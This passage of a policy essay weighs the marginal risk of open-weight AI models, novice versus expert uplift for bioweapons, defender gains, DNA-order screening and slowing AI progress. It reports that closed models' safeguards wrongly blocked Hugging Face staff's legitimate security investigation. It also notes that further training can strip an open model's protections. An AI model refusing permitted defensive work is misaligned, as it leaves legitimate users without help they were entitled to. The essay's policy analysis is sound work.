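Substitutes also matter when a developer is deciding whether to release an open-weight model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

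1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Provide evidence of the additional risk from releasing the model.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The best argument for this approach is that if a search engine or an older model gives the same help, a restriction takes something from legitimate users without preventing any harm. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was not yet good enough to characterise the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Researchers have run much larger uplift trials since then, but mostly with closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare the models with existing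 tools.

Marginal risk can mislead when small increases add up. Suppose each of ten models raises the chance that an attack succeeds by one percentage point over the one before. Because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, no single release looks important, but together they raise the chance by ten points. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

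The risk can also grow after release. The 2026 framework warns that other people may train an open-weight model further and weaken its protections, so a comparison on release day can't show how much harm the model will eventually enable. It recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones. A model that only matches them adds less risk if the closed models' safeguards have little effect, but it could add a lot if those safeguards work well.

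### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Most thresholds depend on what a model does for novices, and some writers on biosecurity think this is a mistake. People with some training should benefit from a model before novices do, because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one or two steps. If developers wait until a novice succeeds before restricting a capability, people with some training may already have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

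People usually reply that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has roughly 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If one in a million people in each group wanted to cause mass death, there would be 300 such novices and, on average, 0.2 such experts. A model that raised each expert's chance of success by 30 percentage points would then add the same expected harm as one that raised each novice's chance by 0.02 points.

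This calculation supports the critics more than it first appears to. No trial could detect a gain as small as 0.02 points, so a null result among novices can't show that they pose less risk than experts. If novices gain nothing, all of *H* comes from people with more skill. Many more people have a bachelor's degree in biology than a doctorate, so those with a bachelor's degree could matter more than either novices or experts.

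The assumption that intent is equally common in all groups is also doubtful. Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have both the expertise and the desire to kill large numbers of others. This is reassuring about experts, but it makes uplift for novices worrying, because a model could give the expertise to someone who already has the desire.

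There is little evidence about whether experts or novices gain sooner. In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, experts appeared to gain more than students. In RAND's trial of computer attacks, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants. Neither difference was clear. Experts are hard to compare with one another because their experience varies so much. Researchers could instead compare each expert with themselves, by having them do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without.

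Until such studies exist, it would be safer to set thresholds using several levels of user skill. This would change which restrictions make sense and when they start. A classifier that stops beginners may do little to stop someone who needs help with only one technical step, and a person with a biology degree is more likely than a beginner to pass a vetting process.

### What defenders gain and lose

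In computer security, part of *B* is protection against the harm in *H*. Companies use models to find and repair flaws in their own software, and a restriction that slows this work can leave more flaws for attackers to exploit. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company, its staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the safeguards misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead.

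The example also shows that legitimate users have substitutes. If they can do the same work with another model, *c* should count only what they still lose after switching. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch, but a hospital or a small company might not know how.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They acknowledged that these models carry real risks, but argued that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open-weight models or in the computing needed to run them. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was at least as likely. He also has a commercial interest,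 because Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The disagreement is partly about timing. If developers give defenders a capable model first, the defenders can repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models preparation time. A restriction can therefore have a lasting effect even if substitutes overtake the restricted model within six months, because repaired flaws stay repaired. But this works only if defenders use the time, and the lag may be too short for organisations that are slow to install updates.

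Defenders can make fewer lasting repairs in biology than in computer security. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* argues that nobody can patch the human body as programmers patch code, so it is more important to stop dangerous pathogens from being made. It quotes MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who argues that vaccines would fail against an attacker able to produce very many new variants. Defenders do have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of earlier RAND research, says this access to tools and knowledge is the only area in biology that still favours defence, and warns that the advantage could shrink. If both sides gained equally in capability, the net harm would therefore probably be greater in biology than in computer security.

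### Safeguards outside the model

Making a biological weapon requires materials as well as knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and whether the sequence is dangerous. Unlike a model's safeguards, this check works the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. It also burdens most biologists very little, because few of them order anything suspicious.

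Anderljung and Hazell recommend a similar combination for drug-discovery models that could also design toxins. Developers would offer the models through a monitored service, with an approval process for researchers who need restricted results. Companies that synthesise chemicals would screen the orders they receive. Anderljung and Hazell think the controls on materials probably matter more than those on the model.

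Governments have started to tighten these checks. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations, according to a report in *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that screening against fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough if people can easily design new organisms. CSIS considers such design well beyond current AI systems but possibly closer than it seems, and warns that efforts to extend the lists could soon fall behind.

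Some researchers would put most of the effort into preparing for outbreaks. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written for War on the Rocks by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones or replace the supplies needed to make viruses. On this view, the most important defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. Preparing for these would also save lives in natural outbreaks, so it may be worth paying for even if *H* is small. But if Esvelt is right about vaccines, these preparations would not be enough against the most capable attackers.

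RAND (2026) combines these approaches in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August. It proposes nine measures:

- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems
- one expands the screening of customers and products for biological materials
- two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments
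- three deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

The mixture reflects differences between attackers. RAND expects that blocking information or materials could stop a person working alone with few resources. A state programme can get round such barriers, but might hold back if it expected others to identify it. The shared warning signs address a problem that no company can solve alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains in its summary that someone who uses several models and suppliers may look harmless to each of them, although the pattern would be clear to anyone who saw all the activity together.

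Adding safeguards lowers the value of each one. If screening stopped 80% of the attacks that a model would make possible, *H* would fall to a fifth of its original size, so restricting the model would prevent only a fifth as much harm. A restriction with large drawbacks might then no longer be worthwhile, but one with small drawbacks probably would be, because nobody knows how well the screening works and one safeguard can compensate if another fails. This helps explain why Guerra favours managed access over blanket bans.

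RAND's strategy relies on judgement about how attackers would behave, and Guerra acknowledges that it is very hard to test the risk of an attack from start to finish. Several measures work less well if the United States acts alone, and some will take years to build. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests there is still time to start but doesn't indicate how much time is left.

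### Slowing progress as a whole

If domain restrictions fail, one response is to slow the development of more capable models in general. The best argument for this is that domain restrictions have limits. Hazardous knowledge has tended to rise with general capability, some dangerous skills may be inseparable from useful ones, and open-weight models catch up within months. A restriction that blocks little, or whose effects soon disappear, isn't worth much even if it has few drawbacks.

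Slowing everything is the least targeted option, because it delays the benefits of a new model along with the harm. Suppose that *H* and *B* are the yearly harm and benefit, and every developer delays its next model by six months. The delay avoids half a year of harm and loses half a year of benefit, so without other effects it is worthwhile only if *H* exceeds *B*. Now suppose that the delay gives defenders time for improvements they would otherwise have made too late, and that these cut the harm by 10% in each of the following five years. That avoids another half-year of harm, so the delay is worthwhile if *H* exceeds 0.5*B*.

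The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how people use the time. Screening DNA orders, repairing software and preparing for outbreaks all take time, so a delay could be more useful alongside these measures than on its own. The researcher writing in War on the Rocks fears that the debate over whether AI will end civilisation could distract from this work.

A delay also works only if nearly every leading developer takes part. If one developer released an equally capable model on schedule, users would switch to it, and defenders would gain no extra time. A restriction on a single domain has the same problem with substitutes, but much less is lost if it fails.
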